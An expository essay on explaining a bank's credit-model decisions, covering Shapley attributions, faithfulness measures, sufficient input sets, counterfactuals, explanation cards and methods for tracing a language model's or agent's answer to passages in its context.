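Suppose the model adds 10 points for a low average balance and doesn't use the highest balance, but the two always move together among the bank's customers. With a marginal baseline, the average balance gets all 10 points. With a conditional baseline, knowing either balance reveals the other, so each one alone raises the expected score by 10. Together they also raise it by 10, so each gets 5, even though changing the highest balance would never affect the score.

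This makes the conditional version misleading for a reviewer who wants to know whether a wrong entry affected the decision. It may suit an auditor who suspects a model infers applicants' gender from their spending. The marginal version, however, can combine one customer's average balance with another's highest balance, creating an applicant whose highest balance is below her average. The training data included no one like that, so the model's score for her may mean little, but it still enters the calculation.

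Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the inputs are independent, which a bank's inputs aren't. The software often determines which version is used. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), the popular package shap mainly estimates marginal values, while shapr estimates conditional ones. Two banks with the same model could therefore send the same applicant different reasons, each calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes attributions to report such choices too. A reviewer needs to know at least whom the applicant was compared with.

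### What a reader can infer from an attribution

Suppose the applicant, who earns £30,000, learns that her income added 16 points to her risk compared with a typical income of £45,000, and wonders whether a £1,000 raise would help. In one model, the risk falls steadily from £30,000 to £45,000, so the raise would help. In another, the risk rises slightly up to £32,000 and then falls more steeply, so the raise would hurt her. Both models give the same risk at £30,000 and at £45,000, and the calculation uses only those two incomes, so income gets 16 points in both.

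Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both linear and complete, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. A reader might use such an attribution to choose between two claims about how the model behaves near a particular case, such as "a small raise lowers the risk" and "a small raise increases it". She has one success rate when the first claim is true and another when the second is true. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee that these two rates add up to more than 100%, the total she could get by tossing a coin.

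The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to bend near the case in question, such as neural networks, and a baseline that includes values outside the range the reader is asking about. If the model in the example had to be a straight line, the applicant could work out its slope from the 16 points. And if she had asked about an income of exactly £45,000, the attribution would have answered her question, provided income didn't interact with any other input.

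The theorem is about guarantees, so attributions can still be informative about many actual models, but the reader can't tell from an attribution whether her model is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. Answering the applicant's question takes one run, with her income set to £31,000. Changing every pair of inputs takes 45,150 runs, which is little work for a computer, and the computer can report just the changes that reverse the decision.

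*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar negative conclusion for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions that give a number to a whole group. For the model that needs both A and B, a single value of 1 for the pair correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but does not show the effect of removing only one.

Another complaint is that attributions can give weight to inputs unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose an applicant's balance includes money she is holding for relatives, and another input records how much. That amount may have no connection with default, but a good model subtracts it from the balance to get the amount she owns. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists Shapley values among many methods that give importance to such inputs. Giving this input importance would mislead someone trying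 to learn what causes default, but it is right for a reviewer, because an error in the input would change the score.

Attributions are easier to defend when a model is nearly additive. In a weighted sum with a marginal baseline, the Shapley value of an input is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight and predict the effect of any change. Small interactions cause only small errors. If the absolute sizes of the joint effects involving income add up to at most 2 points, then setting income to its baseline value changes the score by an amount within 2 points of the attribution. A bank can promise this accuracy if it builds its model as a points table, but with a more flexible model it has to measure the interactions first.

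Attributions may also help developers find faults. A developer who sees that a model gives a large weight to a customer's account number has good reason to investigate, even if the weight is imprecise. She can change the number and run the model again to see whether it matters. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is no great obstacle for her, because she uses the attribution only to decide where to look, but it is a great obstacle for a reviewer who can't run the model and has to take the attribution as evidence.

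### Measures that disagree

There are many measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three well-known ones can each rank a different explanation first. A bank that tests several attributions of the same decision to keep the most faithful one may therefore choose differently depending on the measure it uses.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls without the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency measures how far it falls with only those inputs. They are versions of the two tests applied earlier to the declined loan. Infidelity measures the gap between the change in score that the attributions predict when inputs change and the change that occurs, so lower is better.

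Their example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations and use the two highest-ranked inputs of each for the tests that need a list:

| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
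| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of each single change does worst on both of the other tests. The model isn't especially strange, since adding an input never lowers its score. The measures disagree because the inputs interact. Removing input 3 or input 4 alone changes the score little, but removing both lowers it from 20 to 1.

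The disagreement also appears with real data. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their eight kinds of Shapley value on several datasets, none was best on every measure.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement for an explanation. A list of inputs could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and someone has to choose between these claims before testing the list. They think the explanation's purpose should determine the choice where it can.

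Infidelity measured by single changes seems the most suitable of the three for a reviewer looking for one wrong entry, because it tests what would happen if that entry were corrected. It would miss two wrong entries that matter only together. It also grades all the attributions at once, but the bank's reviewer has time to read only the first few.

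## What can a reader conclude from a short list of the main inputs?

The ten largest attributions show the bank's reviewer which inputs moved the score most, but not whether those ten were enough to produce the decision, or whether a mistake among the other 291 could have changed it. She would know both if she had a sufficient set, because its values fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. After checking every entry in that set, she could ignore the rest of the file.

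This would be an ideal explanation for the reviewer if the set of inputs were always small, but it can be large even for a very simple model.

### A vote among 301 inputs

Suppose the bank replaces its points with a vote. Each input becomes a yes/no question, such as "Is the applicant's income above £40,000?", and the bank approves the loan if at least 151 of the 301 answers are yes. The rule fits in one sentence, but the shortest list of answers that guarantees approval has 151 entries. If the list had only 150 yes answers, the other 151 answers could all be no, and the bank would decline. At 20 words per entry, the list would take almost 13 minutes to read.

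This model has very low Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorems about complex models don't rule out explaining it. The list is long because the approval depends on 151 separate facts, and a reviewer who knows the rule still has to check them.

Sufficient sets for real neural networks can also be long. A simple way to find one is to start with all the inputs and try dropping them one at a time, putting the latest one back if some values of the dropped inputs could change the decision. Each check is a difficult search. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, made the checks faster by merging neurons that behave alike, in a way that guarantees any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

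Time limits ranged from 100 seconds to almost three hours per image. The lists averaged 204 inputs for handwritten digits, 308 for small photographs and 231 for traffic signs. Some might have been shorter with more time, but the guarantee covered only small changes to the unlisted inputs, and covering every possible change could require longer lists.

### Trading certainty for brevity

A list can be much shorter if it only has to make the decision very likely. Suppose the reviewer sees *k* of the yes answers and treats each of the other 301 − *k* answers as a fair coin flip. The bank approves if at least 151 − *k* of the flips come up yes. The probability of approval is close to Φ(*k*/√(301 − *k*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

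| Yes answers listed | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 151 | 100% |

The last three percentage points required another 121 entries. Accepting slightly less than certainty can shorten the list even more when one input dominates. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a weighted sum of 1,000 yes/no inputs in which one input has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1. The model answers yes if the total is at least 1,250. When every input is yes, a list that guarantees the answer must include the heavy input and any 250 others, but the heavy input alone makes the answer more than 99.9999% certain.

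These percentages concern imaginary applicants who share the listed answers. They don't measure whether the rest of this applicant's file is accurate. Suppose the vote was 151 to 150 and one of the yes answers is wrong, so the bank should have declined. A list of 30 yes answers has a certainty of 97%, but if the wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the 151, there is only a 20% chance that it is on the list. For a list of ten, the chance is 7%.

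The certainty a list gives also depends heavily on what the imaginary applicants are like. If each unlisted answer had a 60% chance of being yes instead of 50%, even an empty list would give a certainty of 99.98%. At 40%, a list of ten yes answers would give a certainty of about 0.2%, although the model and the application are the same. Treating the answers as coin flips also ignores correlations between a bank's inputs.

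A search for the shortest list also leaves out evidence on the other side, because including it would lower the list's certainty. Adding one "no" answer to the list of ten, for example, would lower it from 72% to 70%. The reviewer would therefore not learn from the list that 150 answers went against the applicant.

### How short the lists are in practice

A group around the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva has tried to produce lists short enough for a person to hold in mind. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts less than complete certainty because of human cognitive limits, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges that in some domains guaranteed lists are far too long for a person to understand.

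In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), Izza, Huang and colleagues measured the lists for decision trees trained on public datasets and compared them with anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, such as "income below £32,000 and at least one missed payment", together with its precision, the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision. The Anchor software estimates precision by sampling, with a default target of 95%. An anchor's "coverage" is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule, not how much of a decision the explanation mentions.

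The table gives the average number of inputs in the shortest lists that reach each level of certainty. The last column gives the average length and measured precision of Anchor's rules when Anchor, like the other method, sampled all possible values equally.

| Task | 100% | 95% | 90% | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 10.0 (94%) |
| Recognizing letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 13.7 (66%) |
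| Judging chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 (97%) |
| Detecting spam | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 28.0 (65%) |

Anchor did well on chess endgames but badly on spam, where on average 86% of the inputs in its rules were ones the tree hadn't used to reach its answer. The lists with a proven guarantee are short enough to read, but they could never need more than 16 inputs because no path through a tree had more than 16 tests. That limit doesn't apply to a bank's model made of hundreds of trees.

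Izza and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a score for each input much as the bank's points system does. For mushrooms described by 23 inputs, guaranteed lists averaged 10.7 entries. When the researchers aimed for at most seven entries and accepted 90% certainty, the average fell to 3.8. But on a chess dataset with 37 inputs, the same settings produced lists longer than seven entries in 36% of cases. The method doesn't always find the shortest list, so shorter ones may exist for some of these cases.

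They criticize other methods because the same explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan, so it doesn't explain why the bank declined one of them. Any of their own lists with less than 100% certainty has the same problem, but the reader knows how often the list would be wrong, at least for the assumed distribution of the other inputs.

### Finding the shortest list

The shortest list of inputs that guarantees a decision is easy to find for a weighted sum. The software ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, then adds them from the top until the remaining inputs can't change it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarizes results showing that the same problem is NP-hard for decision trees. No algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the trees grow, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The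 problem is believed to be even harder for neural networks.

Accepting less than full certainty makes the lists shorter but harder to find. For a decision tree, a fast search can find a list that guarantees the decision and from which no input can be removed, though a different list might be shorter. If the list only has to give 95% certainty, finding one with no removable inputs is NP-hard. One difficulty is that adding an input can lower the certainty, as the "no" answer did, so removing inputs one at a time may miss a shorter list.

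Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this difficulty disappears for global explanations, where the certainty is an average over all cases. With a fixed dataset, software can efficiently find a global list with no removable entry, even for a neural network, while finding a local one remains NP-hard. It could therefore be easier for a bank to find a set of inputs that usually settles its decisions than to find one that settles this applicant's.

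These results concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Izza and colleagues found nearly minimal lists for their decision trees in about a hundredth of a second. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents more fast approximations. For weighted sums, Subercaseaux and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that may adjust the required certainty slightly. They reason that a customer won't care whether her explanation holds for 95% of applicants or 94.9997%.

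Estimating a list's certainty, meaning how often the decision stays the same when the unlisted inputs vary at random, takes little computation. About 26,500 random completions of the unlisted inputs are enough to get within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many inputs there are. But a high estimate doesn't guarantee that the listed inputs settle the decision. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked anchors for 100 images from each of their datasets, the listed inputs were sufficient for 25% of digits, 3% of photographs and 17% of traffic signs. Anchors are designed only for high precision, so these results don't show that they failed, but a reviewer shouldn't treat an anchor as permission to ignore the rest of a file.

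### A single change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation can be shorter than a sufficient set because it has to give only one way of changing the outcome, while a sufficient set has to rule out every way. If 151 of the 301 answers are yes, changing any one of them reverses the approval, so a counterfactual explanation needs one entry and a sufficient set needs all 151. If all 301 answers are yes, reversing the decision takes 151 changes, so the counterfactual explanation is as long as the sufficient set.

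The smallest reversing change is also easier to compute. For decision trees, fast algorithms exist, although the problem is NP-hard for neural networks.

Many counterfactuals can be true at once. The declined application has at least three that change a single input, since a typical income, a typical loan size or no missed payment would each have brought the score below 100. If an applicant loses the vote with 160 "no" answers, changing any ten of them would get her the loan, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ equally small counterfactuals.

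Software often looks for the smallest change that would have led to approval, but someone has to decide how to compare changes. If the points change evenly with income, an extra £11,250 a year would have been enough. Whether that is a smaller change than removing one missed payment depends on how the programmer weighs income against missed payments.

A bank can exploit this freedom without lying. If it doesn't want anyone to examine its records, it can choose the counterfactual about income. Lists of supporting inputs give it just as much freedom. For an application approved by 151 votes, there are more than 10¹⁵ lists of ten yes answers, all with the same 72% certainty, and the bank could leave out every input it prefers not to discuss. Lenders that name only a few reasons for a refusal have a similar choice.

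The bank could also design the model with its explanations in mind. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless, and that outsiders find it hard to audit explanations afterwards. One precaution against selective choice is to report every change to a single input that would reverse the decision. For the declined loan, the reviewer would then see the missed payment. But for a vote of 151 to 150, the report would have 151 entries.

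### What an explanation reveals about other cases

An applicant who hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £46,000 would be enough too. Günther and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) studied when an explanation justifies any such conclusion.

They start with a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Knowing the score for one case narrows the class to models that give that score, which they call *F*-predict. The explanation may narrow it further to *F*-explain, the models for which the same explanation is also valid. They then draw a random sample *S* of other cases and compare the combinations of predictions that the two groups can produce. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

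Pr( *F*-explain on *S* ⊊ *F*-predict on *S* ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means the explanation rules out at least one combination of predictions. If an explanation is uninformative, the reader can conclude nothing with certainty about the sampled cases that she couldn't already conclude from the score.

By this definition, four popular methods (SHAP, anchors, gradients and counterfactuals) are uninformative when models can be arbitrarily complex. A gradient measures how steeply the score changes with each input at the applicant's exact values. SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, gradients are uninformative for smooth functions, and counterfactuals are uninformative for both.

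| Explanation | Why nothing follows about other cases | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope at one point can be anything without affecting the sampled cases | A limit on how fast slopes can change |
| SHAP | A deep tree can give each sampled case its own tiny region and keep the same attributions | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor | The sampled cases may all be among the rule's exceptions | A limit on depth, or a rule with no exceptions |
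| Counterfactual | It fixes the decision at only one other point | A limit on depth, a limit on slopes if the reader also gets the score, or proof that no closer point reverses the decision |

A limit on how quickly the score can change as an input changes would help the applicant. Suppose the bank guarantees that £1,000 of income never changes the score by more than 2 points. At £45,000 her score would have been 96, which is 4 points below the approval limit, so any income between £43,000 and £47,000 would also have been enough. Without the guarantee, the model could approve her at exactly £45,000 and decline her at £45,001. No bank would want such a model, but she can't tell from the explanation whether her bank is using one.

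A limit on depth may help far less. A tree with 16 levels of questions has up to 65,536 endpoints. The applicant's own case occupies one, so the tree could still give any combination of predictions on 65,535 other cases. A counterfactual occupies one more and reduces that number to 65,534. The counterfactual therefore counts as informative, although the applicant has learned almost nothing from it. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

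The argument about SHAP also requires inputs that can take any value on a continuous scale. If each input has a fixed number of possible values, as the yes/no answers in the vote do, SHAP is informative even without a limit on complexity. But the proof uses a sample that includes every possible combination of answers, which for 301 answers means at least 4 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Günther and colleagues also show that any finite number of explanations can be as uninformative as one (for anchors, if their regions don't overlap). This applies even to auditors who study thousands of SHAP values, but the standard is very strict because it counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. By that standard, testing an unrestricted model on a thousand applications also reveals nothing about the next one, yet auditors reasonably rely on such tests because they reason about probabilities. Günther and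 colleagues leave probabilistic conclusions to future work.

The definition also excludes information about a single point, because a random sample will almost never contain that point. But a reviewer can sometimes need information about only one point. If she learns that the bank would have approved the same application without the missed payment, she knows that correcting the record would change the decision, even if she can't draw conclusions about other applicants.

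### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. Recipients often can't work this out on their own. Huang and Grote mention an argument that interpreting explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople can't be expected to have.

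One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant gets a card explaining that the bank declined her loan because she has no savings, and that she should put 100 Deutschmarks in a new savings account. A normal counterfactual explanation would end there. The card adds that the advice stays valid as long as her savings are above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also states that similar applicants under the age of 26.5 would get the same decision and advice.

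To write this card, the provider has to find a region around the counterfactual where every application succeeds, or a region around the applicant where everyone is declined and the same change helps them all. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is informative if either region exists and uninformative if neither does. The card also shows how large the region is, so an applicant can see whether a tiny change in her circumstances would make the advice fail.

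In the other example, a doctor uses an AI system that predicts heart disease. One patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. Older patients have higher SHAP values for age, so the doctor might conclude that the predicted risk would rise if this patient were older. That can be wrong, because changing the age may also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

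The card compares the patient with the 50 most similar patients. The software varies each one's age, keeps everything else fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk as two lines. The doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction only if the lines are close together.

This check is useful but hard to extend to hundreds of inputs. The diagnosis card needs one plot per input, so the bank's reviewer would have to read 301 plots. A theorem in the paper guarantees that the model is nearly additive around the case if each SHAP value depends little on the other inputs. The mean squared error is at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of inputs and ε measures that dependence. With 301 inputs, *d*² is 90,601, so the theorem guarantees a typical error of at most one point only if the other inputs shift each SHAP value by no more than about 0.003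 points on average. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

A card also can't fix a bad explanation. If the region is tiny or the lines are far apart, the card can only warn the reader. The paper leaves it to future studies to test whether people understand the cards and draw fewer wrong conclusions.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

Even a reliable explanation may not help someone prove that a decision was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that an applicant told "insufficient credit history" can't verify that assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

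Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that besides leaving out detail, an explanation can reveal an error without showing that the decision under review is wrong. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved an almost identical one. If the two deserve the same decision, the bank must be wrong about one of them, but that may be the one it would have approved. They prove similar results for anchors and for LIME, a method that fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case. When such an explanation conflicts with common sense, it shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the case, and most models make some errors.

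They identify three kinds of evidence that do give grounds for reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. If the bank trained 100 models in the same way and 30 of them would approve the applicant, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. This minimum equals the minority's share of the models, so it can never exceed 50%. Such disagreement seems a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but a weak one for reversing the decision automatically.

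Another is evidence that the model never used. For example, a student accused of using AI to cheat could show her earlier drafts. The last is an incorrect input whose correct value would have changed the decision. To use this, the applicant has to see the data the bank holds about her and find out what the decision would have been with the correct values.

The other customer's missed payment is this kind of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues may be a little too pessimistic about explanations here, because a counterfactual about the missed payment would give the applicant half of the proof, and she would only have to show that the payment wasn't hers. But the bank would have to choose that counterfactual over the one about her income, and it has no particular reason to do so if it doesn't know its record is wrong.

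## Can a language model's answer be traced to particular passages among thousands?

Suppose that instead of 301 fields, the bank gives a language model the applicant's credit report, bank statements and letters as plain text. The model writes, "Decline. The applicant missed a payment in March." The inputs are now passages, and the output is text instead of a score. The reviewer wants to know which passage led to the sentence about the missed payment, so she can check whose payment it was.

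### Deleting passages at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed finding such passages by experiment. They call the text that accompanies a question the context, and their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into units, usually sentences.
2. Flip a coin for each sentence to decide whether to delete it, and do this a few dozen times to get a few dozen shortened contexts.
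3. For each shortened context, calculate the probability that the model would write the original answer word for word.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability from the sentences that are present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

In step 3, the software feeds the model the old answer instead of having it write a new one, and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. To explain only the words "missed a payment in March", the software uses the probability of those words given everything before them.

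The fitted formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *p* is the probability of the answer, *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The left side is the log odds, which can take any value, whereas a weighted sum that predicted *p* directly could stray below 0 or above 1.

This resembles KernelSHAP, but the fit also uses the lasso, a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. It works well when only a few sentences matter, in which case it needs far fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, the model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 shortened contexts, the method identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. Each run contains half the text on average, so 32 runs process about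 as much text as 16 passes through the whole context.

One way to test the scores is to delete new random groups of sentences and see whether the scores predict which deletions hurt the answer most. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran this test with three models on three sets of questions and news articles. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

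The method looks for the sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it, so it is useful for finding misreadings. If the model misread "no missed payments in March" in the credit report, and nothing in the file supports the refusal, a search for supporting evidence would return nothing. Deleting the misread sentence would still change the answer, which would show the reviewer where the model went wrong.

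### Passages that repeat each other

Suppose the missed payment appears in the credit report and again in a letter that quotes the report. The model needs to see it only once:

| Passages present | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Report and letter | 90% |
| Report only | 90% |
| Letter only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

If the software deletes either passage alone, the probability stays at 90%, so each passage seems irrelevant even though the refusal depends almost entirely on the information they contain.

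Random deletion does better, because a quarter of the shortened contexts lack both passages. The log odds are 2.2 with at least one of them and −2.2 with neither. Without the penalty, the best weighted sum gives each passage a weight of 2.2. Both passages look important, but the weighted sum predicts that deleting the letter would lower the probability from about 96% to 75%. The actual probability would stay at 90%.

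More copies make this worse, since each additional copy halves the weights. With ten copies, each gets less than 0.01, which the penalty would round down to zero. The software may not even detect an effect. If it uses 32 shortened contexts, there is a 97% chance that every one contains at least one copy, in which case the answer never changes. Loan files often repeat facts, and the one that decided the case may appear on every page.

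Trinh and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens in practice. They gave models multiple-choice questions on computer security, each with six relevant passages. For the largest model, the passage that ContextCite ranked highest recovered, by itself, 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Deleting that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain. They explain that in such cases the remaining passages can supply the same information.

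### Searching for groups of passages

A better report would say that the refusal depended on "the credit report or the letter". That requires scoring groups of passages, and a text divided into 1,000 passages has more than 8 trillion possible groups of five.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for important groups of inputs without testing every group. It illustrates why groups matter with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the words are positive only as a pair.

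SPEX writes the model's output as a sum over groups of inputs:

*f*(*m*) = Σ (−1)^⟨*m*,*k*⟩ *F*(*k*)

Here *m* records which inputs the software hides, *k* is a group, and *F*(*k*) is the size of that group's effect. The exponent is the number of hidden inputs in the group, so the effect changes sign each time the software hides another of the group's inputs. The method assumes that nearly all the *F*(*k*) are close to zero and that the important groups are small.

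It finds those groups in two stages. It first chooses the hiding patterns so that the effects of all possible groups are added into 256 totals. Because few groups matter, many totals contain just one large effect, but the group responsible is still unidentified. The software then repeats the measurements with shifted patterns. Each shift either flips the sign of the effect or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs are in the group, so the sequence of plus and minus signs identifies the group's members.

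Some signs come out wrong because real models don't fit the assumptions exactly. Engineers handle the same problem in messages sent over noisy lines with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the receiver can correct a limited number of errors. SPEX builds one of these codes into its shifts and recovers the group by decoding the signs like a damaged message.

With the settings in the paper, the method takes about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ *n* model runs for *n* inputs, or about 32,000 runs for 301 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. The number grows slowly with the length of the text, but it is high even for short texts because the method needs several sets of 256 patterns and dozens of shifts of each.

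In one test, a model answered a question from 128 sentences taken from Wikipedia articles. The most important group of three sentences that SPEX found was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another test, GPT-4o mini answered an altered trolley problem in which the trolley was rolling away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. It got the answer wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that those two words combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

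Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of runs may be too high for many applications, and that SPEX can fail if many groups matter. The limit of about 1,000 inputs is also low for very long texts. A million-token prompt would have to be split into 1,000 blocks of about 750 words each. The 38,000 runs would process 38 billion tokens, and the reviewer would get a list of blocks, each a page and a half long.

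Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the computation needed by using a pattern they noticed in SPEX's results. When a group of inputs is important, the smaller groups inside it usually are too. When the researchers left out one member at a time from the most important groups in 20 test cases, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the most important.

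Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, because each branch starts with one input and then adds others. ProxySPEX hides random sets of inputs, records the language model's output, and trains a series of small trees to predict it, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It then calculates the effects of groups of inputs from the trees, without running the language model again. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

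Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, which gives each input a separate number, as ContextCite does. Removing the inputs that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso ranked highest. The comparison used 8*n* log₂ *n* runs, or nearly 20,000 for a case with 301 inputs, so the better selection still takes a lot of computation.

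About 200 effects were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy, even though there were trillions of possible groups. At 20 words each, an account of those effects would still take 17 minutes to read. A sentence about a group is also harder to understand than one about a single passage, because the reader has to work out what the passages do together. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and they call for better ways of displaying them.

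### Longer texts

Methods that look inside the model can avoid thousands of separate runs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines three estimates for each token in the text: how much information flows from the token to the word the model is about to write, how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the token, and how much hiding the token changes the prediction.

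This took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. For texts of 2,048 tokens it took 1,230 seconds, or 580 with shortcuts that divide the text into overlapping windows and simplify the sensitivity calculation. The shortcuts lowered the faithfulness score only from 0.58 to 0.55. But windows can miss rare connections between distant parts of a text, and these may matter in a loan file, for instance if a letter on page 40 corrects an entry on page 2.

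Each result takes about a second per text but explains only one token of the answer. Explaining a 500-word answer, which has some 670 tokens, would take around 14 minutes at the full method's speed. A text of 2,048 tokens is only about three pages long, and Pramanik and colleagues list reduced efficiency on long texts among the method's limitations.

### Tracing a claim through an agent's notes

Many systems now work as agents, which look things up and take notes over many steps before they decide. Suppose the bank's agent reads the credit report and notes "one missed payment in March". Twenty steps later, it declines the application because of that note. A method for tracing the final sentence to its source will probably point to the note. The reviewer sees that the two agree and doesn't check the credit report.

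Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, call this provenance collapse. In their example, an airline's agent tells a customer that her travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had worked this out four turns earlier from her health reason for cancelling and an insurance entry in the booking record. Ordinary attribution gave its highest score to the latest turn, which confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance eligibility.

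Their remedy is to repeat the attribution. Starting from the claim, Tokengeist finds up to three earlier turns that seem to have contributed most. If one of them is the agent's own writing, Tokengeist looks for that turn's sources in the same way. If one is the result of a lookup, it goes to the turn where the agent requested the lookup. It stops when it reaches something the user wrote or the agent's original instructions.

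Tang and colleagues collected 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, some with chains of up to 17 steps. They used some of the statements to choose Tokengeist's settings and tested it on the other 3,592. Ordinary attribution found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and the type of conversation, while Tokengeist found between 82% and 94%. Tokengeist was much worse at locating the exact words within a turn. On the longer conversations, the overlap with the correct passages was about 40% at best, so a reviewer would often find the right document but still have to search it.

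The tests also measure something slightly different from what caused the answer. Language models wrote the reference chains, although people checked a sample. And Tokengeist can use one model to trace a conversation that another produced, which helps when the agent's developer keeps its model closed. Such a trace shows where the information could have come from, but it can't prove that the agent used it. Tang and colleagues warn that users may trust such traces too much, and that a correct trace doesn't make the answer true.

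### What the model already knew

A passage can also get a low score because the model learned the same information in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a manual that says a certain command works in an old version of a programming library. The passage supports the answer, but the model gives the same answer without it. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a passage is irrelevant or supports something the model already knew.

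In one study, researchers trained language models on a set of documents and then gave them passages from those documents as context. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the training. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking, agreement was only between 0.34 and 0.56. The researchers also tried to use the methods' scores to tell passages the model had trained on from passages it hadn't. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%.

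Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure, which seems a little unfair. ContextCite is designed to show what happens when someone deletes a passage, so if nothing happens, a low score is correct. But the reviewer may also need to know why the score is low. The applicant's bank statements are unlikely to be in the training data, but general lending rules may be. If the file contains the bank's current rule on missed payments and that passage scores near zero, the model may have already learned the rule in training, or it may have ignored the passage and applied an older rule. The reviewer could find out by changing the rule in the file and checking whether the answer changes.

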